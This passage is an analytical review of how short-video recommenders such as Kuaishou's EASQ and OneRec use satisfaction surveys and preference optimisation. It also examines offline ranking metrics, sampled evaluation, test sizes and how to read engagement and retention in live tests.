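Engineers can minimize this loss directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair gets a weight of 0.5. A pair gets more weight if the policy has since shifted toward the rejected option, and less if it has shifted toward the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could make the language model degenerate.

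### What changes when the reference is a satisfaction network

A frozen reference suits a language model that trains once on a fixed set of comparisons. In a ranker that updates all day, it would soon be out of date. Li and colleagues therefore use the satisfaction network as the reference and let it keep learning. They put the main score y in place of π and the satisfaction score s in place of π_ref, with a stop-gradient so that this loss can't change the satisfaction network. The terms then regroup:

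Main margin = log(y⁺/y⁻)

Reference margin = log(s⁺/s⁻)

Loss = −log σ(β × (main margin − reference margin))

This is an ordinary pairwise loss with a margin set by the satisfaction network. It trains the ranker to score the preferred video above the other by a wider gap than the satisfaction network does. In the original method, the reference keeps the model near its starting point, but the satisfaction network does not do that here because the ranker did not start from it.

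The survey determines the order of each pair, and the satisfaction network affects only how strongly the loss enforces that order, so the loss doesn't train the ranker to match the network's predictions. Predictions for videos without answers don't enter the loss unless those videos belong to a survey pair. This differs greatly from SAQRec, which gives every viewing a pseudo-label.

A margin of this kind could be useful. If the satisfaction network strongly disagrees with an answer, the answer may be a careless tap, and the loss gives the pair less weight:

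Weight = σ(β × (reference margin − main margin))

But EASQ fixes β at 0.1. The table gives the weight for a pair that the ranker already orders correctly with a margin of 0.2, meaning it scores the preferred video 22% higher.

| Reference margin | Satisfaction network's opinion | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Agrees, scoring the preferred video 2.7 times as high | 0.520 | 0.690 |
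| 0 | Sees no difference | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| −1.0 | Disagrees, scoring the other video 2.7 times as high | 0.470 | 0.231 |

At β = 0.1, the satisfaction network has little effect. An answer it contradicts gets only about 10% less weight than one it supports. At β = 1, a contradicted answer would get about a third as much weight as a supported one.

Li and colleagues chose 0.1 as "common practice", a convention that comes from language models. A language model's log probability for a reply is a sum over its words, so small changes per word can add up to a difference of 10, which is enough to change the weight considerably even after multiplying by 0.1. A ranker gives each video a single score, so there is no such sum. EASQ's margins may be larger than those in the table, but the paper doesn't report them.

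Other recommenders have proved sensitive to β. In tests of *RAGR* (2026), which adds written reviews to a user's history, a very small β left the preference signal too weak and a very large one made the recommendations worse. Li's team tuned the overall weight of the preference loss but doesn't report trying other values of β. Raising that weight makes every survey pair count for more but doesn't give the satisfaction network's output more influence.

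The formula also requires positive scores, because it takes their logarithms. Probabilities are never negative, but a ranker's scores can be, and EASQ's other two losses work just as well with negative scores. The paper's only hint of a solution is that the model uses Softplus, a function that turns any number z into the positive number log(1 + eᶻ). If every expert's output passes through Softplus, the score is positive as long as at least one expert is active. The router can in principle switch off every expert, making the score zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the code presumably adds a small constant.

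Logarithms also make the margin in the preference loss depend on the size of the scores. Scores of 1.22 and 1.00 are as far apart in the behavior loss as scores of 10.22 and 10.00, but in the preference loss the first pair has a margin of 0.20 and the second a margin of 0.02.

### Offline results

For the offline tests, Li and colleagues rebuilt three competing methods on EMER. They scored all four systems in two parts of the app, using pairs of videos with different survey answers. HR@1 is the share of tests in which a preferred video came first, and HR@10 is the share in which one was in the top ten. NDCG@5 covers the top five places and gives more credit when preferred videos rank higher.

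| Model | NDCG@5, setting 1 | HR@1, setting 1 | HR@10, setting 1 | NDCG@5, setting 2 | HR@1, setting 2 | HR@10, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMER trained on the answers | 0.335 | 43.8% | 90.63% | 0.347 | 47.0% | 93.84% |
| Google's satisfaction head | 0.348 | 44.6% | 90.82% | 0.355 | 44.9% | 94.53% |
| SAQRec | 0.358 | 46.9% | 90.63% | 0.356 | 48.1% | 94.34% |
| EASQ | 0.373 | 47.7% | 90.81% | 0.378 | 51.1% | 95.03% |

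EASQ scored highest on every metric except HR@10 in setting 1, where Google's method led by 0.01 percentage points, although the paper's text describes EASQ as the best on all of them. On average, EASQ's scores were 2.9% higher than the best competing score in setting 1 and 3.4% higher in setting 2.

The lead in setting 1 may be less reliable than it appears, because the systems may not have been tested on the same number of cases. SAQRec's hit rates there suggest a test of only 32 cases, but EASQ's don't. The table also omits the original EMER, which was trained on behavior alone, so it can't support the researchers' statement that adding survey answers improved EMER.

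Li's team removed one part of EASQ at a time and reported that every removal made the ranking worse, with the removal of LoRA hurting it most. They published these results only as a chart. Removing LoRA takes a trainable input away from the satisfaction network and survey information away from the main input, and the test can't separate the two effects. The worse ranking without the preference loss supports training the main score on survey pairs, but it doesn't show that the DPO form is necessary. A better comparison would keep the survey pairs and set the reference margin to zero. At β = 0.1, that version might perform almost identically to the original.

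Giving the preference loss more weight improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse. The best weight for the satisfaction loss differed between the two parts of the app, so a platform would have to tune it for each feed.

### The seven-day live test

Li and colleagues then ran EASQ on 5.1% of Kuaishou's main traffic for seven days, with the existing ranker as the control.

| Outcome | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
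|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Seven-day lifetime | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Comments | +0.179% | +0.978% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Ratio of positive to negative answers | +1.601% | +1.692% |

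For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, the increase in setting 1 is about 14 seconds. The test measures retention by seven-day lifetime. The increase doesn't show whether the extra time is good for users, but this test at least includes their survey answers, which SAQRec's live test did not.

The last three rows contain only two independent results, because dividing the change in satisfied answers by the change in dissatisfied ones gives almost exactly the ratio in the last row. This match also suggests that the changes are relative. For example, if 700 of every 1,000 answers had been "satisfied", setting 1 would raise that to about 706.

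Li's team calls the main improvements statistically significant but doesn't report margins of error or the number of survey answers. If 70% of the answers were "satisfied" and each group gave 100,000 answers, the 95% margin of error on the change would be about ±0.57%, so the 0.531% gain in setting 2 could be due to chance. With a million answers in each group, the margin would be ±0.18%.

The paper also doesn't describe weighting survey answers to account for who responds, either in training or in the live results. EASQ therefore learns what satisfies people who answer surveys, and the live test evaluates it using answers from the same kind of people.

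The survey answers may not account for all of the gain. EASQ also gave the main task new expert networks and a new router, and the researchers don't say whether the control had them. A control with the same architecture and no survey answers would show how much the answers contributed.

### Later Kuaishou systems

Two Kuaishou teams have since used EASQ as a starting point, and their offline tests show how the survey answers changed the ranking. Shao and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings and predicted behavior on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for EASQ than for EMER on seven of the eight predictions, including watch time (0.598 versus 0.667) and long views (0.668 versus 0.731), and higher only for comments. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with noise added to the predictions. Agreement fell for the three measures of watching and for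 shares, but rose for likes, follows and comments.

Agreement with predicted watch time should fall if the survey answers contain information that watch time misses. But actual watch time rose in EASQ's live test, so a ranking can apparently follow the predictions less closely and still lead people to watch more.

Shao and colleagues' method gives more weight to pairs on which behavioral signals conflict. It doesn't need survey answers, but in their questionnaire test they added it to EASQ, which learns from such answers. The share of tests with a preferred video in first place rose from 48.5% to 53.1%. They also found that the ranker's uncertainty about a pair correlated at 0.65 with the gap between the survey's order and the average order from behavior. So when the behavioral signals agree with one another, the survey usually agrees with them too, and its answers are most informative where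 the signals conflict.

Both teams added their methods to EASQ in seven-day live tests. Time in the app rose by a further 0.074% with the method from Shao's team and 0.124% with the one from Huang's. On most other measures, Huang's method gained less over EASQ than over EMER (0.46% against 1.20% for follows, for example). Huang and colleagues suggest that the survey answers had already removed some of the noise their method corrects. Shao's results don't fit this explanation well, because that method gained more over EASQ than over EMER on time in the app, watch time, likes and follows. Neither team reports survey answers from its live test, so it is unknown whether users were more satisfied than with EASQ alone.

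*SaFRO*, from Kuaishou's search team, uses "satisfaction" in yet another sense. It gives a search that the user doesn't have to rewrite a higher reward if the next search comes soon for that user, and if the user returns the next day. A person who found the answer and stopped searching would therefore count as less satisfied than one who kept searching for new things.

### Preference optimization in generative recommenders

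Generative recommenders use DPO in a form closer to the original. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kuaishou system that generates a whole list of videos at once. Users see only one list per request, so they never choose between two. For a random 1% of training examples, OneRec therefore generates 128 lists and scores them with a reward model. The highest-scoring list becomes the preferred option and the lowest-scoring list the rejected one.

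| Part of the method | DPO for language models | EASQ | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | People comparing replies | Survey answers | Reward model trained on behavior |
| Reference | Frozen starting model | Satisfaction network that keeps learning | Previous version of the same model |
| Options in a pair | Two replies | Two videos | Two lists of videos |

OneRec's reward model learned from watch time, views, follows and likes, not from surveys, so OneRec's DPO stage aligns recommendations with predicted engagement. Each new version starts as a copy of the reference model, which then limits how far the new version drifts, as Rafailov et al. intended.

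In a live test on 1% of main traffic, OneRec increased total watch time by 1.21% without the preference stage and by 1.68% with it. Using 5% of examples instead of 1% required five times the computing power for little further benefit.

The offline results are harder to trust because the same reward model chose the training pairs and scored the final recommendations. By its estimate, the preference stage raised the highest like probability among the generated lists from 6.6% to 12.0%. But Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the live system was weaker on interactions such as likes than on watch time.

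Kuaishou soon moved from DPO to reinforcement learning. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes using a learned preference score as the reward. *OneSearch-V2* (2026), a paper on shopping search, criticizes such reward models for overfitting to a narrow part of the historical record. It instead uses users' behavior directly as the reward, as the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* had done with playing time.

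*GenRec* (2026) reports a month-long test at JD.com in which reinforcement learning raised the recommender's gain in clicks from 8.5% to 9.5% and in transactions from 7.3% to 8.7%. In November 2026, *ReAlign* (2026) listed further uses of preference optimization in search and advertising. Its summaries mention rewards, clicks and online feedback, but not surveys.

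## Measuring agreement with satisfaction through ranking metrics

Before a platform tries a new ranker on users, its engineers usually test it offline, on recorded data. An offline test can take minutes, while a live test may need weeks and risks giving some users worse recommendations. The engineers hide some of what users did or answered, let the ranker order the videos, and calculate a metric that is higher when the right ones are near the top. The score depends heavily on the metric, which videos count as right, and which other videos they are ranked against.

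### Two orders of five videos

Suppose a user has rated five videos from one to five stars, and a rating of four or five counts as satisfied. Two rankers order the videos differently.

| Place | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooking lesson (5 stars) | Prank (3) |
| 2 | Political argument (1) | Cooking lesson (5) |
| 3 | Celebrity gossip (2) | Travel film (4) |
| 4 | Prank (3) | Celebrity gossip (2) |
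| 5 | Travel film (4) | Political argument (1) |

The hit ratio at k (HR@k) is the share of lists with at least one satisfying video in the top k places. At k = 1, order A scores 1 and order B scores 0. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) treats the hit ratio as another name for recall, the share of all satisfying videos that reach the top k. The two are the same only if each list has exactly one satisfying video. At k = 3, both orders have a hit ratio of 1, but order A has a recall of 0.5 and order B has a recall of 1.

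Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first satisfying video, so order A scores 1 and order B scores 1/2. The average reciprocal rank over many lists is called the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) counts every satisfying video, but gives less credit further down the list. A video in place r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), and the total is then divided by the best total possible:

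Order A: (1 + 0.387) / (1 + 0.631) = 0.85

Order B: (0.631 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.631) = 0.69

AUC compares each satisfying video with each video that isn't, which makes six pairs in this list. Order A ranks the satisfying video higher in three of them, and order B does so in four.

Kendall's tau uses the full star ratings and all ten pairs. It subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and divides by the total. Order A has four pairs in the right order and six in the wrong order, for a tau of −0.2. Order B has eight right and two wrong, for a tau of 0.6. The pairwise agreement rates are 40% for A and 80% for B.

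| Metric | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| HR@1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 |
| NDCG | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Switching from A to B makes three metrics worse and two better. The three that get worse depend mostly on the top of the list. First place is worth twice as much as second in reciprocal rank and 1.58 times as much in NDCG, whereas in AUC a move from place 101 to 100 counts as much as a move from 2 to 1. Order A is better if an app plays a single suggested video when the current one ends. Order B is probably better in a full-screen feed, where the user would see the political argument right after the cooking lesson.

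### Clicks or answers as the target

Zhang and colleagues scored SAQRec on how high it ranked each user's most recent click among 99 random videos. A ranker can score higher on this test while serving users worse, because people regret some of their clicks. In SAQRec's data, 29% of questionnaire answers were negative. Suppose users also regretted 29 of every 100 test clicks. If an old ranker puts 30 of the 71 satisfying videos and 10 of the 29 regretted ones in first place, its hit ratio is 40%. If a new ranker puts 28 satisfying videos and 16 regretted ones in first place, its hit ratio is 44%.

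Holding back each user's last click can also make the test too easy. Users' records end on different days, so the training data include events that happened after some of the test clicks. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) recommends splitting the data at a fixed date instead. In its comparison, the choice of split mattered little for a dataset covering only 18 days. SAQRec's data cover a week, so holding back the last clicks may not have improved its results much.

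Li and colleagues tested EASQ on pairs of videos with different questionnaire answers, which is much closer to the stated goal. They don't explain how they kept test answers out of training. EASQ's NDCG@5 (0.373) was lower than its HR@1 (47.7%), so many of the test lists must have held several preferred videos. If a list contains only one, NDCG@5 can't be lower than HR@1, because a preferred video in first place scores 1 on both. Like EASQ's training pairs, the test lists probably combine answers from different requests or people, so the test may reward a model for learning who rates generously.

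Missing ratings are a particular problem for NDCG. If a user has rated two of 500 candidate videos, engineers must either ignore the other 498 or count them as unsatisfying. Counting unjudged items as bad can distort comparisons between algorithms, according to *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026). In Tian's simulations in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020), missing data sometimes made a recommender that only suggested popular items look better than a perfect personalised one. Measuring pairwise agreement only among rated videos avoids guessing about the rest.

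### Ninety-nine random videos

SAQRec's test has a further weakness, because it compares the clicked video with 99 random videos, which are easy to outrank. If a model would rank the clicked video 1,000th among all 381,150 in the dataset, a random video has only a 0.26% chance of ranking higher, so the clicked video comes first among the 100 in 77% of tests. A clicked video ranked about 2,660th would still come first in half of them.

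The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can place a video in roughly the top 1% of the catalogue. That is a reasonable test of a candidate generator, but a ranker has to distinguish between a few hundred videos that are already plausible.

Random samples can also reverse a comparison between models. Rendle gives an example with 10,000 items and five tests, each with one right answer, so the reported average precision is the same as MRR.

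| Recommender | Places of the right answers | MRR, all items | MRR, 99 random items | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0.990 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0.555 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.843 |

Only recommender C ever ranks the right item where a user might see it. Its MRR is ten times the others' on the full catalogue but the lowest of the three on the sample. Items ranked 2nd and 100th out of 10,000 get nearly the same rank in a sample of 100, so a metric designed to favour the very top ranks no longer does so. As the sample shrinks, every metric behaves more like AUC, which sampling leaves unchanged on average. Repeating the test with new samples doesn't remove the error, because it is a bias.

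This happens with real models too. Krichene and Rendle (2021), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, summarise an experiment on MovieLens film ratings in which sampled metrics made the worst recommender look like the best. On one shopping dataset, Hidasi and Czapp found that a model led another by 8.1% in recall at 20 when both ranked every item, but trailed by 4.7% when tested against 100 random items. On another dataset, a 49.5% lead in recall at 1 became a 1.6% deficit.

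Krichene and Rendle propose a correction that scales the place in the sample back up to the full catalogue. With n items and m random ones:

Estimated place = 1 + (n − 1) × (place in sample − 1) / m

For SAQRec's test, second place in the sample becomes 3,851st place overall, while first place stays first. The correction identified the better model more often in their experiment, but it made the scores noisier. It also can't recover distinctions that the sample never captured, such as the difference between 5th and 500th place. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this the "blind spot" at the top of the list.

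Ranking every item is often feasible. Hidasi and Czapp ranked 172,756 items for each of 887,369 test cases in 205 seconds on one graphics processor. When that is too slow, they suggest sampling users instead of items. For a production ranker, the most realistic test set is the list of candidates it received.

Even when an offline test ranks every item, incomplete data can lead it to put models in the wrong order. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked about 100 versions of recommendation models twice, once with ordinary offline tests and once with much more complete records of what users liked or watched. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. On MovieLens, where 51 people had judged a large pool of films, the best tau was 0.43, which means the ordinary test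 ordered about 72% of model pairs the same way as the fuller records. Testing against all films usually worked better than testing against a uniform random sample.

On KuaiRec, a Kuaishou dataset in which 1,411 people watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, every version of the ordinary test had a negative tau, from −0.17 to −0.59. With or without sampling, of two models, the one that did worse on the ordinary test was more often than not the better one on the fuller record. Parajuli and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes partly from models built for star ratings, which had to treat the fraction of a video watched as a rating. The fuller record also measures watching, not satisfaction. Still, the ordinary test used a table that was 16% full, and survey answers are far sparser.

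### Marking one's own work

An offline test is circular if the satisfaction model used to train the ranker also provides the test labels. The ranker then scores higher for matching the model's predictions, even when those predictions are wrong.

Suppose a satisfaction model orders 65 of 100 pairs as users do. The old ranker also gets 65 right. Both are right on 50 pairs and both are wrong on 20, so they agree on 70. Engineers then train the ranker until it copies the satisfaction model exactly. Its agreement with the model rises from 70% to 100%, while its agreement with users stays at 65%. If the old ranker had been right on more than 65 pairs, the training would have lowered its agreement with users.

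The obvious safeguard is to test on real answers that neither the satisfaction model nor the ranker saw in training, as Christakopoulou and colleagues did for Google's satisfaction head. Held-out answers expose errors the model learned by chance from individual replies, but not errors that come from the survey itself, since the same kinds of people answered the same question about videos chosen by the same old ranking. The test also becomes less reliable when engineers reuse the same answers to choose between versions. If they try 20 equally good versions on a test with a margin of error of ±1 point, the top scorer will typically look almost a point better than it is.

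Another safeguard is a separately built judging model, like the one Google used in its live tests. The researchers say infrastructure and the need for fresh predictions kept them from using it in the reward, so the separation seems to have been partly for convenience. A judging model can score every viewing, so comparisons are far less noisy than with the few real survey answers. But it can still share the first model's mistakes. If fans of one topic are unusually keen to answer surveys, for example, both models may overrate that topic.

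To limit the old ranker's influence on which videos get rated, a platform can put a random candidate into a small share of feeds and survey some of the people who see it, much as YouTube promotes random videos to tune its weights. This gives users some worse recommendations, and the people who reply are still not a random sample. Kuaishou's seven-second rule would reduce the benefit, because viewers would swipe away many of the random videos before the question appeared. Videos drawn from the whole catalogue would also be too easy to tell apart, for the same reason as SAQRec's 99.

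Weighting by propensity can correct the test for recorded differences in who answers. A pair enters the test only if both viewings produce an answer, so if the answers are independent, the pair's weight is one divided by the product of the two propensities. With propensities between 1% and 4%, the weights range from 625 to 10,000. If a tenth of the pairs have ten times the weight of the rest, 10,000 pairs give only as much precision as about 3,300 equally weighted ones.

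The weights still can't correct for satisfied viewers being more likely to answer the survey. This bias affects pairwise agreement less than most measures, because each test pair contains one satisfied and one dissatisfied answer, however many of each the survey collects. The expected agreement changes only if the gap in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied viewers varies across videos or people.

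### How many pairs a test needs

A trustworthy offline test of a new ranker could follow these steps:

1. Choose the metric and the smallest gain worth having before looking at any results.
2. Train both rankers and the satisfaction model on data up to a fixed date, and test on answers given after it.
3. Have each ranker score the candidates that were really available, and compare only videos that the same person rated, ideally in the same session.
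4. Score the satisfaction model on the same pairs, to see whether the new ranker has learned anything beyond it.
5. Report the results with and without propensity weights, and separately for randomly shown videos.
6. Calculate the margin of error by resampling users, because pairs from one person aren't independent.

The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two rankers disagree, since a pair that both order the same way can't favor either. Let d be the share of pairs they order differently and g the gain in pairwise agreement. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level:

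Pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × d / g²

| Gain in agreement | Rankers differ on 10% of pairs | Rankers differ on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 0.5 points | 31,400 | 62,700 |

Testing the rankers on separate sets of pairs would be wasteful, because detecting a one-point gain would take about 37,600 pairs for each ranker if agreement is around 60%. If careless answers reverse a tenth of the pairs, a true one-point gain appears as 0.8 points, and the number of pairs needed when both rankers are tested on the same set rises from 7,800 to about 12,300.

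Pairs from the same person are hard to collect. At Kuaishou's response rate, fewer than 1% of people who watch 200 videos a day would answer twice in a week. If 71% of answers are positive, about 41% of those people would give one positive and one negative answer, so collecting 7,800 pairs in a week would take more than two million such users. The largest platforms have that many, but the two answers would usually come from different days, and a ranker's scores may not be comparable across requests. Pairs can be collected faster from frequent responders, though people who answer that often may be unusual. SAQRec's users gave an average of 4.5 positive and 1.8 negative answers in a week, enough for about eight pairs each. A platform could also invite a small random group to rate two videos in the same session.

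Each platform still has to find out which offline metric predicts what its live users will say. Wilm and Normann describe a way to do this in an abstract for RecSys' *Session 9* (2025). They trained one model that could serve several test groups at once, each with a different balance of offline metrics. They ran it at the online retailer OTTO to see which metrics rose along with clicks, purchases and units sold. A video platform could run the same experiment with survey answers as the outcome.

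## Reading engagement length and retention in live tests

An offline score can only suggest that a new ranking is worth trying on users. Survey answers are scarce in the live test that follows, so companies also look at engagement length (how long people watch or stay) and retention. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts said tests typically last between three days and three months, and they cite a survey of 13 organizations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less. But the companies care about results much further out, such as how many people will still be using the app every day in six months.

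### What the measures count

Companies don't always define these measures in their papers. The table gives the usual meanings.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time per item | Average time on one video | A shift toward longer videos |
| Session length | Time from opening the app to leaving it | Fewer visits, or time after the user wanted to stop |
| App stay time | All time in the app, often per day | Whether people came more often or stayed longer |
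| Sessions per user | Number of visits | Visits that notifications prompted |
| Seven-day lifetime | Days out of seven with any use | How long or how good each day's use was |
| Next-day return | Whether the user comes back the following day | Habit |
| Satisfaction-weighted engagement | Engagement weighted by predicted satisfaction | Lower satisfaction that longer use outweighs |

Average time per user can also rise because light users leave. Suppose 90 users spend an hour a day in an app and ten spend ten minutes. If those ten quit, the average rises from 55 minutes to 60, even though total use falls.

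Visits can increase without any change to the recommendations. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest test of badges, the small marks on an app's icon that signal something new. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the longer run.

Satisfaction-weighted engagement still rewards length. If someone watches for 60 minutes with an average predicted satisfaction of 0.80, the weighted total is 48 minutes. At 66 minutes and 0.75, it is 49.5. The total rises even though average predicted satisfaction falls and the unsatisfying part grows from 12 minutes to 16.5. Christakopoulou and colleagues guarded against this at Google by separately reporting unsatisfying engagement, which fell.

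### Better videos or a feed that is hard to leave

Suppose a new ranking raises time spent in the app from 40 minutes a day to 44. People may be staying longer because the videos are better, or because the feed has become harder to leave. If the videos are better, survey answers should improve, dismissals should fall, and people should eventually use the app on more days. If the feed is only harder to leave, these measures should stay flat or get worse.

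According to Sigerson and colleagues, Microsoft's search engine Bing once deliberately made its results less relevant, which produced something close to the second pattern. People put more effort into rewording their searches to complete the same task, so engagement measured by the number of searches would at first have seemed to improve. Over time, though, they lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

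The pattern is harder to interpret on a video feed, because each of the other measures has limits. Item-level surveys cover one video at a time, so they can miss overstaying. Retention can stay flat even if the extra time was worthwhile, because someone who already opens the app every day can't add another day. Rising retention doesn't prove that the extra time was worthwhile, because people may return from habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives, as Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*.

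Zou's team tried to separate wanted from unwanted viewing. They call it "tolerance" when someone opens a video out of curiosity, realizes it isn't what they wanted, and keeps watching anyway. In two surveys, with 6,644 and 3,864 participants, people described this as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. In records from shopping and video platforms, users with more signs of tolerance, such as shallow viewing, were also less active.

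The researchers then changed the training data on a video platform with millions of users, so that the recommender no longer treated signs of tolerance as ordinary interest. Next-day retention rose by 0.67% in the best of several deployments. This supports treating some watch time as weak evidence of interest, or even as evidence against a recommendation. But the researchers measured success by whether users returned, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from users valuing the videos and how much from habit.

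### Early results that later reversed

Two older tests are the standard warnings against judging a ranking by its first few weeks. Cunningham and colleagues take the first from a 2017 account by YouTube's Cristos Goodrow. YouTube had begun ranking "trashy", tabloid-style videos lower. Three weeks later people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change.

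Facebook tested the opposite change by removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The largest effect came from removing the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content. An internal document from 2019 shows that after one month these users were more active on most measures, and about 0.4% more posts appeared on their screens. After two years, according to a book published in 2023, they were less active than other users.

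If YouTube had decided after three weeks, or Facebook after a month, each would have chosen the ranking that eventually lost. The public accounts of both tests are secondhand and give no margins of error. Facebook's comparison is also hard to interpret because a ranking rarely stays the same for two years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that many long tests compare a series of changes rather than one fixed change.

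In another test, Facebook sent users only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Although the test still measures the result in time spent, it comes closer than most to separating habit from value, because people who get fewer prompts have to decide for themselves to open the app.

### How often results reverse

Most of the workshop's experts thought such reversals were rare, and that published examples make them look more common because surprising results are more interesting. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

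This is less reassuring for satisfaction alignment than for most product changes, because the experts thought reversals were more likely for changes to content quality or relevance signals, and predicted satisfaction is close to a quality signal. The Netflix comparison also ended at two months, while YouTube reported its recovery at three.

Even without a reversal, an early result can badly understate the size of an effect. On social media, according to the workshop, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, about 15% of it is visible on day seven, 28% on day 14 and 88% after three months. After a week, a ranking that would eventually add 0.2% to daily users would then show a gain of only 0.03%, and one that was slowly driving people away would look almost harmless.

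Cunningham, Sigerson and their colleagues cite two tests in which the effects also grew slowly. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. When Facebook moved some users toward a chronological feed, their time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

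Short tests also miss the people whose return would be most informative. Someone who opens an app on one random day in 30 has only about a one in five chance of appearing in a seven-day test, while a daily user is certain to appear. People who have already left because the feed disappointed them don't appear at all, so a short test can't show whether a better ranking would bring them back.

### Predicting later effects

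Companies can't run every test for a year, so they look for surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for later ones. The simplest surrogate is the early effect on the same measure. For example, a platform might use the change in daily users after a week to estimate the change after six months. The workshop's experts said this is often hard to improve on, at least for deciding whether to launch something.

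A more elaborate surrogate combines several early measures into one forecast of the long-term outcome. Engineers can fit the forecast to ordinary user records, but they may then mistake correlation for causation. The same risk arises when a platform uses such records to choose ranking weights. In a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, several methods based on ordinary records gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

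Yu and colleagues cite a strong correlation between favorable survey answers and daily users at TikTok, but they don't say that it comes from experiments. Both numbers might rise during school holidays, for instance, so a ranking that improves the survey answers wouldn't necessarily bring more people back.

Past experiments are a better basis for a forecast, but chance differences between the test groups can mislead because they affect several measures at once. A group that happens to contain more enthusiasts will have both more watch time in the first week and better retention later. Across many tests, watch time will therefore seem to predict retention even if none of the changes had any effect. One remedy is to split the users in each test into two halves at random, then compare the early effect in one half with the later effect in the other. Any real effect of the change is common to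 both halves, but chance differences in one half don't carry over to the other.

The forecast can also fail once teams start optimizing for it. Suppose that in past tests, people who were active on day seven tended to be active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification on day seven. Activity that day would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60.

*PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a reliability score for early measures, based partly on how well they correlate with the later outcome and how often the two change in the same direction. One of its tests uses data from 7,176 users of a short-video platform to simulate 30 experiments, each comparing personalized recommendations with random ones. Adding a survey term to a working feed changes the recommendations far less than that. The later outcome was total watch time or retention, so a high score would show that early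 watching predicts later use, but that use may not be good for the user.

### The published systems side by side

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking helps retention. Companies have published more since then, but the public evidence is still limited.

| System | Test length | Engagement length | Survey answers | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
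| SAQRec (Kuaishou) | 7 days | Up | Not reported | Not reported |
| EASQ (Kuaishou) | 7 days | Up | Better | Seven-day lifetime up 0.04% |
| Satisfaction reward (Google) | Over a month | Not reported | Better | Not reported |
| Interest survey model (Meta) | Not stated | Not reported | Better | Up, no figure |
| Return question (Meta) | 14 days | Not reported | Not reported | Sessions up 0.03% |
| Survey model (TikTok) | Not stated | Not reported | Fewer complaints | Up 0.01% |

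Only SAQRec and EASQ give figures for time spent, both from seven-day tests at the same company. Meta says total engagement rose with its interest model but doesn't define "total engagement". Google ran the longest test with a stated duration but doesn't report whether users returned.

TikTok's figure comes from a long-term reversal test, in which a company typically returns some users to the old version after a launch. The figure measures the effect of one upgrade to the survey model's design, not of the whole model. Yu and colleagues don't report how long the test ran or give a margin of error.

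None of the six shows the worst pattern, in which time spent rises while survey answers get worse. Four report better survey answers, and the other two report no survey answers. The four don't show whether people stayed longer than they wanted to, because their surveys covered single videos and only EASQ reports both survey answers and time spent.

### Does more time show sustained value?

Li and colleagues make the strongest claim about time, writing that EASQ's gains in app stay time and watch time indicate "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization". But a system built purely to maximize watch time would also increase both. EMER, the Kuaishou ranker that learns only from behavior, raised time in the app by more than 1% when it replaced a hand-designed formula, while EASQ raised it by about 0.4% over a newer ranker. If extra time proved lasting value, EMER's result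 would be stronger evidence of it than EASQ's.

In the EASQ test, stay time rose by 0.401% and seven-day lifetime by 0.042% in the first of the app's two parts. If stay time is a total per user, about nine tenths of the increase came from longer use on each active day, and only a tenth from additional days. The split was nearly the same in the second part. For users who open the app five days a week on average, a 0.042% increase amounts to one extra day of use a week among roughly 480 people.

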